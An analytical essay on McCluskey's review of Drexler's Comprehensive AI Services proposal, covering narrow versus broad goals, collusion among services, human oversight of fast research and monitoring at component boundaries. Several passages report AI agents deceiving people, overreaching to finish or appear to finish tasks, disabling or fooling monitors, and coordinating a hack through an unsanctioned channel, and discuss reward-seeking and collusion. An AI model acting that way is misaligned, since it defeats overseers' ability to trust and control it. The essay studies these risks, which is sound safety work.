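# Peter McCluskey's review "Drexler on AI Risk" and the debate over Comprehensive AI Services

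## What did Drexler propose, and what did McCluskey review?

*Drexler on AI Risk* is Peter McCluskey's review of a book-length report by Eric Drexler. In the report, Drexler argued that very capable artificial intelligence need not be a single machine pursuing its own goals. McCluskey, an investor, posted the review on his blog, Bayesian Investor, on 30 January 2019 and on the discussion forum LessWrong two days later. He thought Drexler's account was more hopeful and closer to existing software practice than Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), then the standard book on the dangers of advanced AI. But he gave only about even odds that Drexler's account would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe.

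Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* came out in January 2019 from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford where Drexler worked across the hall from Bostrom. It began as a series of Google Docs that he circulated between December 2016 and November 2018, mostly in response to arguments among people working on AI safety. It still reads like a series of documents, with forty loosely connected sections, most of which have a full sentence for a title. Drexler apologised in the preface for terms that shift from one part to another. McCluskey called the report a good starting point that someone should turn into something more rigorous.

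Drexler made his name in nanotechnology. A profile from his Oxford years, *Eric Drexler*, traces his work in the field to a 1981 paper on building things with atomic precision. According to MIT Technology Review, his books *Engines of Creation* (1986) and *Nanosystems* (1992) described self-replicating "assemblers" that would make almost any material atom by atom. He is now an affiliate of GovAI, which researches AI governance. McCluskey came to AI from the technical side. For his master's thesis at Brown University, *Feedforward and Recurrent Neural Networks and Genetic Programs* (1993), he trained neural networks that forecast sunspot counts well but weekly stock market indices poorly. He had also reviewed *Superintelligence* on his blog in 2014, so he knew the view that Drexler was arguing against.

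### The self-improving agent

That view goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could then build a better machine, which could build a better one still, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed a version in which the explosion takes place inside one artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, a general-purpose AI that pursues open-ended goals in the world. The agent repeatedly redesigns itself, a process called recursive self-improvement.

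In the usual idealisation, the agent has a utility function, which ranks outcomes by value, and it acts to bring about the highest-ranked outcomes. Staying switched on, becoming more intelligent and acquiring more resources will help it achieve almost any outcome. If its abilities also grow faster than anyone can respond, it may gain decisive power over the rest of the world, and the human future then depends on whether its designers gave it the right utility function.

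Drexler tried to undercut two arguments people had made that such agents would arrive more or less inevitably. One was that self-improving AI would tend to produce them on its own. The other was that they would be so useful that someone would be unable to resist building them.

Yudkowsky's case for alarm has since relied less on self-improvement. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of his later book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the book's disaster scenario deliberately uses AIs that cannot improve themselves much. Arguing that explosive progress needs no self-improving agent therefore does little to weaken that later case. In 2019, though, the debate centred on the self-improving agent.

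### Improvement without a self

Drexler's alternative starts from the observation that AI systems come from research and development. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), his slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico on 3 January, covers the whole argument in half a dozen short questions and answers. It describes research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate", such as devising training algorithms, assembling benchmarks, searching for better network architectures, designing chips and testing prototypes. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none of them requires a system that can do everything.

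In the report, Drexler deduces the next step from the assumption that advances in AI will let people automate all human tasks, a piece at a time. Those tasks include the parts of AI research that people still do by hand, so advances in AI will let people automate those parts too. AI then speeds up the research that produces better AI, and each gain makes further gains easier. This process is recursive improvement, whether or not any system modifies itself.

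The opening assumption is a very large one, but Drexler's opponents had already granted it, since anyone who expects a machine to outdo people at everything must expect it to outdo them at AI research. The deduction leaves the timetable open, and Drexler said his model assumes nothing about how fast tasks are automated or which come first.

Drexler could point to early cases of automated AI research. By 2017, researchers were using automated search to find network architectures and training rules better than those people had designed. People still had to define the search space, and Drexler expected fundamental ideas to depend on human insight for some time. He thought this narrower automation still mattered because it would shorten the time between one person having an idea and everyone else being able to use it.

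No system in this loop has to rewrite itself. Many separate tools and teams each improve some part of the technology, much as the research community already does, and it is the technology as a whole that improves. Drexler also argued that putting the entire process inside one agent would make it harder to achieve, because the process would be just as complicated and the builder would also have to supply tight integration and autonomy, which the research itself never needed. He has kept to this position. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide to his more recent essays, lists as one of their lessons that recursive improvement looks much more inevitable than recursive self-improvement.

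McCluskey saw a precedent for Drexler's AI proposal in Drexler's earlier work on nanotechnology. Drexler had first described nanotechnology as using machines that copy themselves. After people began to worry about "grey goo", a runaway mass of such machines, he recommended small factories instead. No single machine in them could replicate itself, but people could use the factories' output to build better factories. McCluskey observed that in both fields Drexler had removed the "self-" from a dangerous process and kept most of its power. He suspected that the nanotechnology background had shaped Drexler's view of AI, but added that this was little evidence of whether the view was right.

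### Services, and agents among them

In Drexler's model, a service is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translation and image recognition are services to people, while the perception and route-planning components of a self-driving car provide services to other parts of the car. Drexler uses the name Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) for the state that AI development tends towards, in which general AI capability comes from many services, including services that develop new ones.

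That last item is the most important. Suppose a client wants something that no existing service provides. Some services interpret the request and ask for clarification, others propose designs, others build and train a candidate, and rival services criticise and test it before release. The client gets a new service, and the pool as a whole has the open-ended ability to take on new tasks that people usually mean by general intelligence, although no single service has it. Drexler said in a 2018 London talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI".

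This rests on a distinction between learning and competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly, and an expert intelligent for being able to solve hard problems. People have both capacities, so it is easy to overlook that a capable machine need not keep changing itself as it works. Software developers routinely separate the two. They train a system in one place and release a fixed version somewhere else, which they can test beforehand and replace later.

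Drexler thought that economics favoured the separation, because a self-driving car that learned only from its own journeys could not compete with cars that pooled their experience. A company that pools the experience of N cars collects a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time, and its training cost per car also falls as 1/N.

Drexler's model includes agents. He was inclined to call a system an agent if it is best thought of as directed toward goals, plans how to reach them and interacts with the world. By that standard, a self-driving car is an agent. He expected people to want many such agents, each with a bounded job, but he disputed the idea that general AI has to be an agent or that progress in AI depends on having one. In his account, the development system produces agents, and customers choose whether to use them.

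His argument that an AGI agent would offer "no compelling value" follows from the same premises. People value AI for what it does for them, such as driving a car or proving a theorem. Each of these is a service, and comprehensive services cover all of them by definition, including coordinating the others behind one seamless interface. Anyone who thinks an AGI agent could do more has therefore either misunderstood the model or rejected it as unworkable.

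A complete set of services could, by definition, do whatever an agent could do, but developers might take longer or spend more to reach that capability by building services than by building an agent. McCluskey's main uncertainty about CAIS was whether they would.

### The translator that knows everything

The example to which Drexler returned most often is machine translation. A translator, in the mathematical sense, is a function from strings to strings:

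$$T : \text{string} \to \text{string}$$

A translation system's task ends once it has turned a text from one language into another, but there is no obvious limit to the knowledge that would help it do this well. It would translate a chemistry textbook better if it knew chemistry, and a novel better if it understood human motives.

Drexler saw the beginnings of this in Google's systems of the time. One network had learned to translate among a dozen language pairs. Researchers found that sentences with the same meaning produced similar internal representations in different languages, which suggested that the network was encoding something like meaning. It still had no purpose beyond translating the next piece of text. Drexler argued that further optimisation would not give it one, because developers who reward a translator for both quality and efficiency penalise any computation used for anything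 else.

The translation example shows that a machine can have vast knowledge without open-ended goals, which counters the view that a sufficiently knowledgeable machine must start to scheme. It is unclear how far the example generalises, because translation is an unusually tidy task and Drexler left open how many other tasks resemble it. He also warned that the risks could be enormous if the same understanding of the world were used by an autonomous corporation that maximises profit without constraint. The translator is therefore safe because of the job people have given it, and that safety lasts as long as they keep assigning jobs of that kind.

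### A forecast and a recommendation

Drexler was both predicting that AI would develop in this way and urging that it should. The title of Section 4 of the report states that the model "includes both descriptive and prescriptive aspects", and the slides describe it as ["Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive"]. Drexler argued that developers were already building AI as services, that this pattern could scale up to systems far beyond human ability, and that it avoided the classic dangers of the self-improving agent. He therefore recommended that developers stick to it deliberately. He considered this a lucky coincidence, since developers will more readily adopt a safety strategy that fits what they are already doing.

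The model is harder to test because it is both a forecast and a recommendation. If companies start building open-ended agents, that is evidence against the forecast but not against the recommendation, which arguably becomes more urgent. The forecast is also weaker than it may first appear, because Drexler predicted only the order of events. He expected that very powerful services would come first, or readily could, and that any AGI agent would then appear in a world that already had them. He thought somebody would likely build such agents "unless actively prevented", given how many people dream of creating them.

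### What McCluskey took the proposal to be for

McCluskey read the report as an attempt to replace the way that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had framed the subject, in a field too young to have settled on any framework. Before going into the differences he listed three claims that, by his reading, Drexler does not dispute:

- an intelligence explosion might come somewhat suddenly and fairly soon;
- it is hard to align an AI's values reliably with human values;
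- recursive self-improvement, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine it, would be seriously dangerous.

McCluskey thought Drexler probably disagreed with them on some details, and noted that Drexler was more cautious than most writers about making predictions on any of the three. But Drexler shared enough of their worries that these disagreements could not explain why he approached safety so differently.

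The report supports this on the intelligence explosion and self-improvement. Drexler called the automation of research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and he wrote that self-modifying agents could pose existential risks if not properly directed or constrained. There is less agreement on values. When a questioner in London asked whether the problem of aligning AI with human values still existed in his framework, Drexler replied that the classic version imagines "The AI" deciding the future of the universe, whereas with services the question is what you want done in each bounded task. He accepted that the old difficulties return for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. For other tasks, he thought people could mostly avoid solving the problem in its hardest form.

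McCluskey wrote that CAIS "isn't a full solution to AI risks", and Drexler had not presented it as one. A section of Drexler's report covers the risks that services bring, including more powerful criminals and products that please the people they harm. McCluskey credited the proposal with three more limited aims. One was to lower the risk that the first AGI to cross some threshold of ability conquers the world. In Drexler's scenario, that AGI would face defenders who already have superhuman services, including some for security.

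It would also keep AI systems corrigible, meaning that they let people correct, change or shut them down, somewhat beyond the point where AI reaches human level. Ordinary software is more or less corrigible by default, because its developers can replace one version with another, and they have no reason to expect resistance from a service that does its task and stops.

It would also let people put off finding a permanent solution until they had more intelligence to apply to it, some of it supplied by the services themselves. All three aims depend on the services remaining bounded, as Drexler described them, even after developers have combined many of them into systems that can do almost anything.

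## Can general AI be built from parts with narrow goals?

McCluskey thought the most important difference between Drexler and the Bostrom–Yudkowsky camp was Drexler's objection to making advanced AI a single general-purpose agent. In *Drexler on AI Risk*, he described this as a difference between narrow goals, which are limited to a specific output, and broad goals, which concern "large parts of spacetime". Drexler wanted developers to build broad abilities out of many components with narrow goals, as they do with ordinary software, and McCluskey saw no need for such a system to acquire a broad goal.

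McCluskey gave clear examples of narrow and broad goals. Some software waits for a command, produces a result and returns to its prior state. At the other extreme is a general-purpose agent whose designers want it to maximise a company's share price. Customers, rivals, regulators and newspapers all affect that price, so almost anything the agent could do might serve its goal. Drexler's report has a similar case, in which someone gives a trained system free access to the internet and the objective of moving money into certain accounts. The system could then bet on a fall in prices and cause the fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

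A goal can be broad even when the task sounds modest. Drexler recalled the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that a machine told only to play the best possible chess could pursue that goal by turning all the resources it could reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler proposed limiting the time and resources for a task as well as its subject. A program that has three minutes to choose a move, using only the computer it runs on, gains nothing from a ten-year plan to build more computers.

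McCluskey believed someone could make the distinction fairly rigorous, though he disliked the existing descriptions of it and wanted better names. He singled out memory as the difficulty.

### What memory does to the distinction

Software that returns to its prior state is a function from an input $x$ to an output $y$. Software with a memory $m$ also changes its own state:

$$y = f(x) \qquad \text{versus} \qquad (y, m') = g(x, m)$$

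Suppose a publisher sends a novel to a translation service one chapter at a time. Without memory, the service may translate a character's nickname three different ways, so the developers let it keep a glossary. The service no longer returns to its prior state after each job, but its goal still looks narrow because the glossary only helps it translate the next chapter.

Now suppose the developers start training the service on how much work each publisher sends over the following year. The same memory can record which editors complain, which never check the result and which respond well to flattery. Influencing customers can now improve the service's score. The code for storing and retrieving notes may be the same as before, and only the period over which the developers score the results has changed. They could have lengthened that period in small steps, from a chapter to a book to a series,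 and it would be hard to say which step made the goal broad.

McCluskey gave the voice assistants Siri and Alexa as a real example of this. Their designers have some incentive to give them goals that extend well into the future, so that they adapt better to each customer. He could imagine such goals fitting comfortably within CAIS, but also making the assistants behave much like agents.

Drexler wanted developers to control a system's memory from outside. They can run a fixed copy of the system on many problems without letting it carry anything over from one to the next. This suits a theorem prover, but an assistant is less useful if it loses what it learned about its user each day.

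Developers also carry lessons from fixed copies into later versions. Version seven of the translator may have no information about version six's customers, but its developers will have kept whatever made those customers come back. Drexler recognised something similar when he wrote that a whole economy of services would show "tropisms", or general tendencies, towards self-preservation and acquiring resources, because useful software survives and attracts investment. He denied that this amounts to a will, any more than an ecosystem has one. That seems right, though an economy without a will can still do a good deal of harm.

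### Could developers agree on a line?

McCluskey accepted that a bright line might be impossible to explain to laymen, but he had a "strong intuition" that machine-learning developers could explain it to each other well enough to agree on the cases that matter. Drexler was less optimistic. He wrote that there is "no bright line between safe CAI services and unsafe AGI agents" and, in a later section, that there is none between agents and non-agents. He therefore asked for research on how to design stable and transparent systems, and on how a collection of services might begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

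Both men could be right, because a range can have clear cases at each end without a sharp boundary between them. Drexler's claim holds if there is a continuous series of intermediate cases, and the translator example provides one. McCluskey's claim holds only if the systems people actually build fall mostly near the two ends, and if developers can tell where a system falls from things they control, such as its training objective, memory and permissions.

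The first condition is doubtful if customers will pay for assistants that remember them and work unattended. The second fails if a system can learn a goal different from the task its developers set, because the developers could then agree about the task and all be wrong about the goal. McCluskey did not argue against either possibility, so Drexler's position is the safer one.

### Do narrow tasks produce narrow goals?

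Drexler expected pressure for efficiency to keep other components' goals narrow, just as it keeps a translator on its task. Optimised components, he wrote, "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". The designer of a racing car leaves out passenger space for much the same reason.

This is a good argument about traits that cost something and earn nothing. It is weaker for traits that tend to accompany success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines these with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a population. If $z$ measures a trait and $w$ measures how strongly selection favours each individual, the part of the equation that deals with selection is

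$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

The average level of a trait therefore rises whenever the trait is correlated with success, whether or not it causes the success. In the paper's simplest experiment, the researchers trained a small artificial policy by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but the researchers also gave the actions a second trait that was correlated with quality. This trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, closely following the equation. Training could not create the trait if no action showed it at the start.

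A goal that helps with many tasks could spread in the same way. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study the effect of more varied training. It hypothesises that variety favours reward-seeking, in which a system works out what will earn reward and acts on that. This habit can earn reward in every environment, while a trick that works in only one is reinforced only there. In the model, enough variety made reward-seeking dominant by the end of training even when it was very rare at the start. The variety required grew roughly as a power of the initial rarity.

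The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for reward-seeking by teaching a model that its grader wanted one thing and some other authority, such as its users, wanted another. They ran the test at different stages of training to see whom the model tried to please. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate their effect in the open model Olmo 3 but did not find it.

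Reward-seeking also fits awkwardly into McCluskey's two categories. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward on the current episode, meaning the current run of a task. It has the same goal in every task, but the goal covers only the current episode, so the system might cheat on every task without ever making long-term plans.

Evaluators have seen working agents behave more like this than like systems seeking power. The *June 2026 progress report* from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached in order to finish, or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. Putting a time limit on a component's goal may therefore remove the worst danger but still leave users unable to trust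 the component.

If the toy model is right about variety, it supports Drexler's advice to train separate components on separate tasks, and it counts against training one model on everything and then assigning it narrow jobs.

### When many agents do not add up to one

Even if every component has a narrow goal, the whole collection might act as one agent with a broad goal. Many people working on AI safety had assumed that a system of rational agents would act this way. Drexler responds to that assumption in Section 6 of his report.

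Drexler began with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices meet a few conditions of consistency, it acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Drexler pointed out that these conditions are easy to meet. An agent that does nothing meets them, and so does one that acts only once, because it has no chance to contradict itself. A translator can be perfectly rational in this sense even if its only goal is to translate the current sentence.

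Section 6.7 adds that a system made of rational agents need not maximise any utility function. For example, two design services might compete for a client's work. Each can work hard or coast, and the table lists service A's score before service B's.

| | B coasts | B works hard |
|---|---|---|
| **A coasts** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A works hard** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A scores higher by working hard whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both work hard and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had coasted. A single agent that valued both scores would have chosen to coast. Each service maximises a utility function, but together they do not maximise any function that rises with both their scores. This is excellent for the client, and Drexler called such uncooperative behaviour a feature of the design.

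The example assumes that each service follows causal decision theory and so treats the other's choice as something it cannot affect. Under functional decision theory, a rival that some AI safety researchers prefer, an agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Two identical services that followed this theory, and knew they were identical, would compare 3 with 1 and both coast. Drexler's claim still holds, because he said only that rational agents *need not* act as one. Services with different designs, or with no knowledge of each other's design, could get 1 each.

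Functional decision theory also provides no rule for merging different goals. Suppose three reviewing services rank designs X, Y and Z from best to worst. The first ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. If they report their rankings honestly, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, which is a cycle that no utility function can represent.

The two identical services expose a weakness in Drexler's case against collusion. He argued that fixed functions cannot negotiate, but copies of the same procedure can coordinate without communicating. Diversity among the systems is a better protection. Drexler considered the worry that superintelligent systems with a shared decision theory would collude even in near-isolation. He replied that systems clever enough to infer each other's existence would also infer the existence of specialised rivals and adversarial judges, and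 would see that deception was risky. That reply depends on the rivals being different, and they are less different if developers adapt both the designer and its critic from one foundation model (a large model trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks).

Drexler's other, more practical objection to treating many agents as one was that a client can talk to the critic without the designer present, which would be impossible if the two were really a single agent. Neither objection shows that a particular collection of services is safe. Drexler accepted that people could combine services into a full AGI agent, and that agent-like behaviour could emerge unintentionally.

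McCluskey's comparison with nanofactories depends on the same point. In his version, the AI counterpart of a nanofactory is a set of services with narrow goals that coordinate without becoming a unified agent. A factory designer can leave out the equipment a machine would need to copy itself, but it is less obvious what the designer of a set of services should leave out. McCluskey did not think Drexler's view was the only one that reflected its origins. He thought Yudkowsky's resembled science fiction in which one man saves or destroys the world, and he could have told similar stories about mainstream AI researchers.

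### Opaque parts and readable connections

Building from parts may also make a system easier to supervise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had worried that nobody can judge the safety of a large neural network that people can't interpret. McCluskey suspected that any complex model of the world is inherently hard to analyse, so he would have been pessimistic if safety required understanding such a model.

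Drexler thought people could learn a lot from the boundaries between components. A component cannot pass on information it never received, however it encodes its messages. Developers can also watch which services a system calls on. They would expect a system that organises food production to call on services for cooking and delivery, but a call to one for synthesising neurotoxins should set off an alarm. Developers can test whether an unreadable signal contains a certain kind of information by training a second network to extract it.

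McCluskey accepted most of this, provided that designers care about keeping the connections readable. He worried that speed would give them a reason not to. Readable protocols help human developers work faster, but letting AI systems generate new systems with less readable protocols might be faster still. Agents have since communicated outside the channels their developers gave them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents using an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the AI platform Hugging Face.

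The components have turned out to be easier to see inside than Drexler expected. METR found in June 2026 that the most advanced models relied on reasoning in natural language for hard tasks, so people could probably monitor them by reading that reasoning. Monitoring systems in use caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though agents could disable or fool them. Drexler had assumed that developers would struggle to see inside a component but would control its connections, whereas in this incident they lost control of the connections.

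### The test of the self-driving car

All these safeguards require developers to keep building AI from separate parts, and McCluskey was unsure that they would. Modularity normally makes software easier to develop, but it seemed to matter less in machine learning, where a typical system learns from scratch many things that another component could have handled. But developers usually combine machine learning with conventional software, and he quoted a 2015 Google paper which found that learning code is only a small fraction of real machine-learning systems. He also suspected that research papers make AI look more monolithic than it is, because each paper concentrates on one new feature.

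He wondered whether people underrate decentralised AI, as they underrate markets, because it is hard to picture. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky did not seem prone to underrate markets, so he put little weight on this explanation.

McCluskey then proposed testing CAIS by counting the independently trained machine-learning modules integrated into a self-driving car's main driving software. He expected more than ten if CAIS is generally correct, and fewer than ten if Drexler is wrong about modularity. McCluskey found no clear answer in a quick search and asked his readers for one.

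The prediction is commendably specific, but the number of modules depends heavily on how they are defined. Suppose a car has one large visual network that feeds twelve smaller branches, for lanes, traffic lights, pedestrians and so on, and a separate network that plans the route through them. Counting by function gives at least thirteen modules. Counting by independent training runs gives two if the developers trained the visual network and its branches together, and perhaps only one if they then trained the whole system together on recorded driving, although the car does the same job either way.

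The test also covers only part of what Drexler claimed. He expected a self-driving car to have distinct components for vision and planning, so a car that ran on one undivided network would count against him on that point. But he also argued, in a section of the report, that AI services are compatible with end-to-end training, in which one network learns a whole task directly from inputs to results. Driving a passenger to a chosen address is a bounded task however many networks perform it. A car with one network could therefore fit his model of general AI, and using many networks wouldn't prevent a car from being part of a system with a broad goal.

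Drexler doubted that end-to-end training would suit systems meant to do everything, because he could not see what single objective would efficiently train one network for witty conversation, driving and AI research. Even for a single task, he argued, separate components can learn from situations that rarely arise in that task. Children seldom chase balls into the road but often chase them in playgrounds, so a car would benefit from a model of human behaviour trained on both settings.

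Counting modules does not measure the kind of separation that Drexler's safeguards need. A more useful test is whether engineers can replace the component that recognises pedestrians without retraining the one that plans the route, and whether they can test each separately.

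## What could push developers towards agents anyway?

Developers could know how to build general AI from bounded parts and still choose not to, because a rival that gives the whole job to one agent and stops checking its work might finish sooner or spend less. In *Drexler on AI Risk*, McCluskey expected no easy way to find out whether services could keep up with agents.

### Can people oversee fast research?

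In Section 24 of his report, Drexler argued that human oversight need not slow AI research. People can slow a research loop by participating in it, for instance by choosing each experiment. People who guide the research set its objectives and assess its results, and people who monitor it watch what it uses and produces so that someone can step in. Drexler placed guidance and monitoring outside the loop, so developers could automate all the participation and still have people guide and monitor the research.

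McCluskey was unsure whether to believe this, partly because he had trouble deciding which kind of agent to compare services with. An agent that needs no human feedback might be much faster, but one that often asks for approval would face many of the same delays.

Drexler's argument also has a gap, because monitoring avoids delays only if nobody acts on it. Suppose a research loop produces a new training method every day, and a safety team needs a week to study each one. After sixty days, the team has studied eight. The developers can either use the other fifty-two unexamined or delay using them. Drexler expected AI to help with monitoring, which would let the team study more methods, but AI would also speed up the research.

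METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarised its main estimate as capabilities advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own research probably accounting for most of the gain. This fits Drexler's forecast of recursive improvement but offers little support for his claim about oversight, because people can be outside a fast loop without understanding what happens in it. Outsiders will struggle to check the assessment, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

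McCluskey also wondered whether people expect unified agents to be more powerful because of their experience with businesses. Elon Musk and Bill Gates pursue goals with unusual drive, while the post office and the cable company Comcast are bureaucracies whose employees mostly do not. He was tempted to conclude that a unified agent would be more visionary and keener to improve. But he distrusted the comparison because it treats a machine like a person, and because he had no more rigorous argument than that the patterns looked relevant. The comparison is also suspect because Musk and Gates are famous for gambles that succeeded, and few people remember equally driven founders whose companies folded.

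He also distrusted Drexler's extrapolation from software practice, because experience with ordinary software, like experience with people, may be a poor guide to something this new. He didn't have much confidence in any alternative either.

### Curing cancer in steps

Section 24 covers basic research, such as algorithms and training methods. It excludes applications that act directly on the world, many of which Drexler expected to need extensive human involvement. McCluskey's main example, curing cancer, is such an application.

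In Section 28, Drexler discussed a case from a paper by Nate Soares, in which someone tells a superintelligent system to cure cancer without harming anyone. Soares pointed out that this order may still leave the system free to steal resources, cover the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnap test subjects. McCluskey worried about a subtler failure, in which the system misjudges what people would accept as a cure and opts for freezing their bodies or uploading their minds to a computer, where they would have no tumours.

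With services, nobody gives that order. Researchers might ask one service to survey the mechanisms behind a particular tumour and another to suggest drug targets, then choose which targets to pursue. Design services propose molecules, and rival services look for reasons each will fail. Before any experiment on animals or people, another service describes how the plan is likely to affect people, and an ethics board decides whether to go ahead. Regulators, doctors and patients still make the decisions they make now, but with better advice. If a subtask is too hard to evaluate, people reject it and ask for a different one, and they would also reject a proposal to upload the patients.

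Drexler pointed out that law and regulation already require much of this checking, so oversight is "part of the task". McCluskey guessed that the checking would delay a cure by hours to months compared with using an agent, and that most people would consider the delay reasonable in exchange for lower risk. He could think of no realistic case in which delay would create a strong incentive to use an agent, but he found the cancer example "close enough to be unsettling".

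Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so a complete cure that arrived a month earlier would save about 800,000 lives. A laboratory director who believed an agent could deliver the cure that much sooner would have a moral argument as well as a commercial one for skipping the checks, and that should unsettle people.

McCluskey worked through the example with objections from the researcher Wei Dai in mind, and found it hard to model how CAIS would handle it. He decided that CAIS would sometimes depend heavily on people's judgement about which tasks to assign. It would depend less on AI's ability to predict human approval, as long as experts knew how good the predictions were and restricted access to the riskier services. He expected machine-learning researchers to find a safe way to use CAIS, but thought that making it nearly idiot-proof would take "significant trial and error".

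### When people are too slow

Readers on LessWrong soon gave examples where even an hour would be far too long. One suggested high-speed stock trading, where software already acts faster than anyone can supervise it, and cited the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss within the hour. Regulators concluded that unsupervised trading algorithms had contributed to the crash, though others credited the algorithms with the quick recovery. Someone replied with the example of military AI, where goals are harder to specify than profit and there is a strong incentive to get ahead of the enemy.

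Drexler had already conceded much of this in Section 27. He expected people to hand over "tactical" decisions, such as steering a missile or trading at high frequency, because slower competitors would lose. He thought they could keep "strategic" decisions, where quality matters more than speed. For example, American planners have spent decades revising a nuclear strategy that allows for an overwhelming response at very short notice. A system able to make excellent strategic decisions could instead give people a list of excellent options, so that they could still choose quickly.

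Trading shows that people will give up control over fast actions. In a later post, *Agenty AGI* (2022), McCluskey considered whether they also have to give the trading system a broad goal. He granted that, in some sense, the best trading software might come from telling an AI to maximise returns over a long period. But he expected safer designs to earn about as much in most cases. Developers could finish all the learning and strategy before deployment, and leave later improvements to a separate process. They could also limit the system's goals to patterns in numbers, or to the next number it outputs. Such a program might still help cause another Flash Crash, but it would have no reason to resist being switched off.

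McCluskey also drew a comparison with chess, where people and computers worked well together for about a decade before human unreliability made the person mostly a liability. He took this as evidence that CAIS is a stopgap, though one that might gain some time.

The other comparison is an imaginary company called Peter's Paleo Pizza. While it has a few hundred employees, its owner can dictate every policy, but this takes most of his attention. With thousands, he has to delegate, and he wants staff who can balance taste against health without asking him. If he wants to expand further, he stops managing and invests in many companies, rewarding those that maximise the long-run value of their profits. McCluskey said this broad goal clearly violates the limits Drexler wanted on services.

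The pizza company is a harder case for Drexler than trading, because the owner gives up strategic decisions for lack of attention, without any emergency. Drexler predicted that senior decision-makers would choose to keep their authority unless they were highly confident in AI's choices, and he is probably right about what they would want. But an executive who picks from a list of options too complicated to evaluate has little real authority.

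### Who gets there first?

McCluskey wrote that much depends on whether relatively responsible organisations develop CAIS well before anyone else can build equally powerful AI. He considered this plausible, but also one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis. Nanotechnology developers had clear reasons to prefer factories to self-replicating machines, which were more dangerous and offered few advantages. It was harder to tell whether AI agents had advantages.

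McCluskey expected companies like Google and OpenAI to be satisfied enough with the progress from services that moderate concern about risk would keep them from trying anything more dangerous. A poorly funded startup or a lone hacker might be more inclined to take the risk of building an agent. They couldn't do so if AI needed expensive hardware, but Section 40 of Drexler's report gave McCluskey reason to doubt that it did.

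In that section, Drexler estimated whether a machine running at 1 PFLOP/s, or $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations a second, could match the basic capacity of a human brain. For each of several tasks he compared two fractions:

$$R = \frac{f_{\text{brain}}}{f_{\text{machine}}}$$

Here $f_{\text{machine}}$ is the share of the machine needed to do the task at human speed, and $f_{\text{brain}}$ is the share of the brain's activity needed for an equivalent task. A Google image classifier processing ten images a second used about $10^{10}$ operations a second, or one hundred-thousandth of the machine's capacity. The visual cortex makes up at least a tenth of the brain, and Drexler supposed that a hundredth of the cortex could do comparable work, so the equivalent task would need a thousandth of the brain. By that measure, the machine has a hundred times the brain's capacity.

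| Task | Share of the machine | Assumed share of the brain | Ratio $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-3}$ | 100 |
| Transcribing speech | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-3}$ | 1,000 |
| Translating text | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-2}$ | 100 |

The assumed shares of the brain are informed guesses, since no brain does exactly what these programs do. But they would have to be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more to reverse the result. Estimates based on imitating neurons are far less favourable to machines, because simulating a brain in detail takes much more computation than doing some of its jobs another way.

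McCluskey reported this as a finding about "existing supercomputers", which understates his own worry, because Drexler was writing about affordable commercial hardware. Drexler's reference machine cost $150,000 in 2017, so a small startup could have bought one. Nvidia sold it as a "deep-learning supercomputer", but a leading supercomputer of that year was about a hundred times as powerful.

A startup couldn't have paid for the training. Drexler calculated that his machine could train the systems in the table in a few hours to a few weeks. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 singles out models whose training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and the same machine would need about 317 years to perform that many. Drexler had allowed for large training costs by noting that developers can spread them over many uses, but somebody still has to pay them up front.

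Frontier AI development now involves very large sums of money. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported in Fortune that Anthropic had made an operating loss on quarterly revenue of $17 billion. Nat Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, put the company's spending commitments at more than $895 billion, mostly for infrastructure. That would buy nearly six million of Drexler's machines at the 2017 price, though much of the money will go on serving customers.

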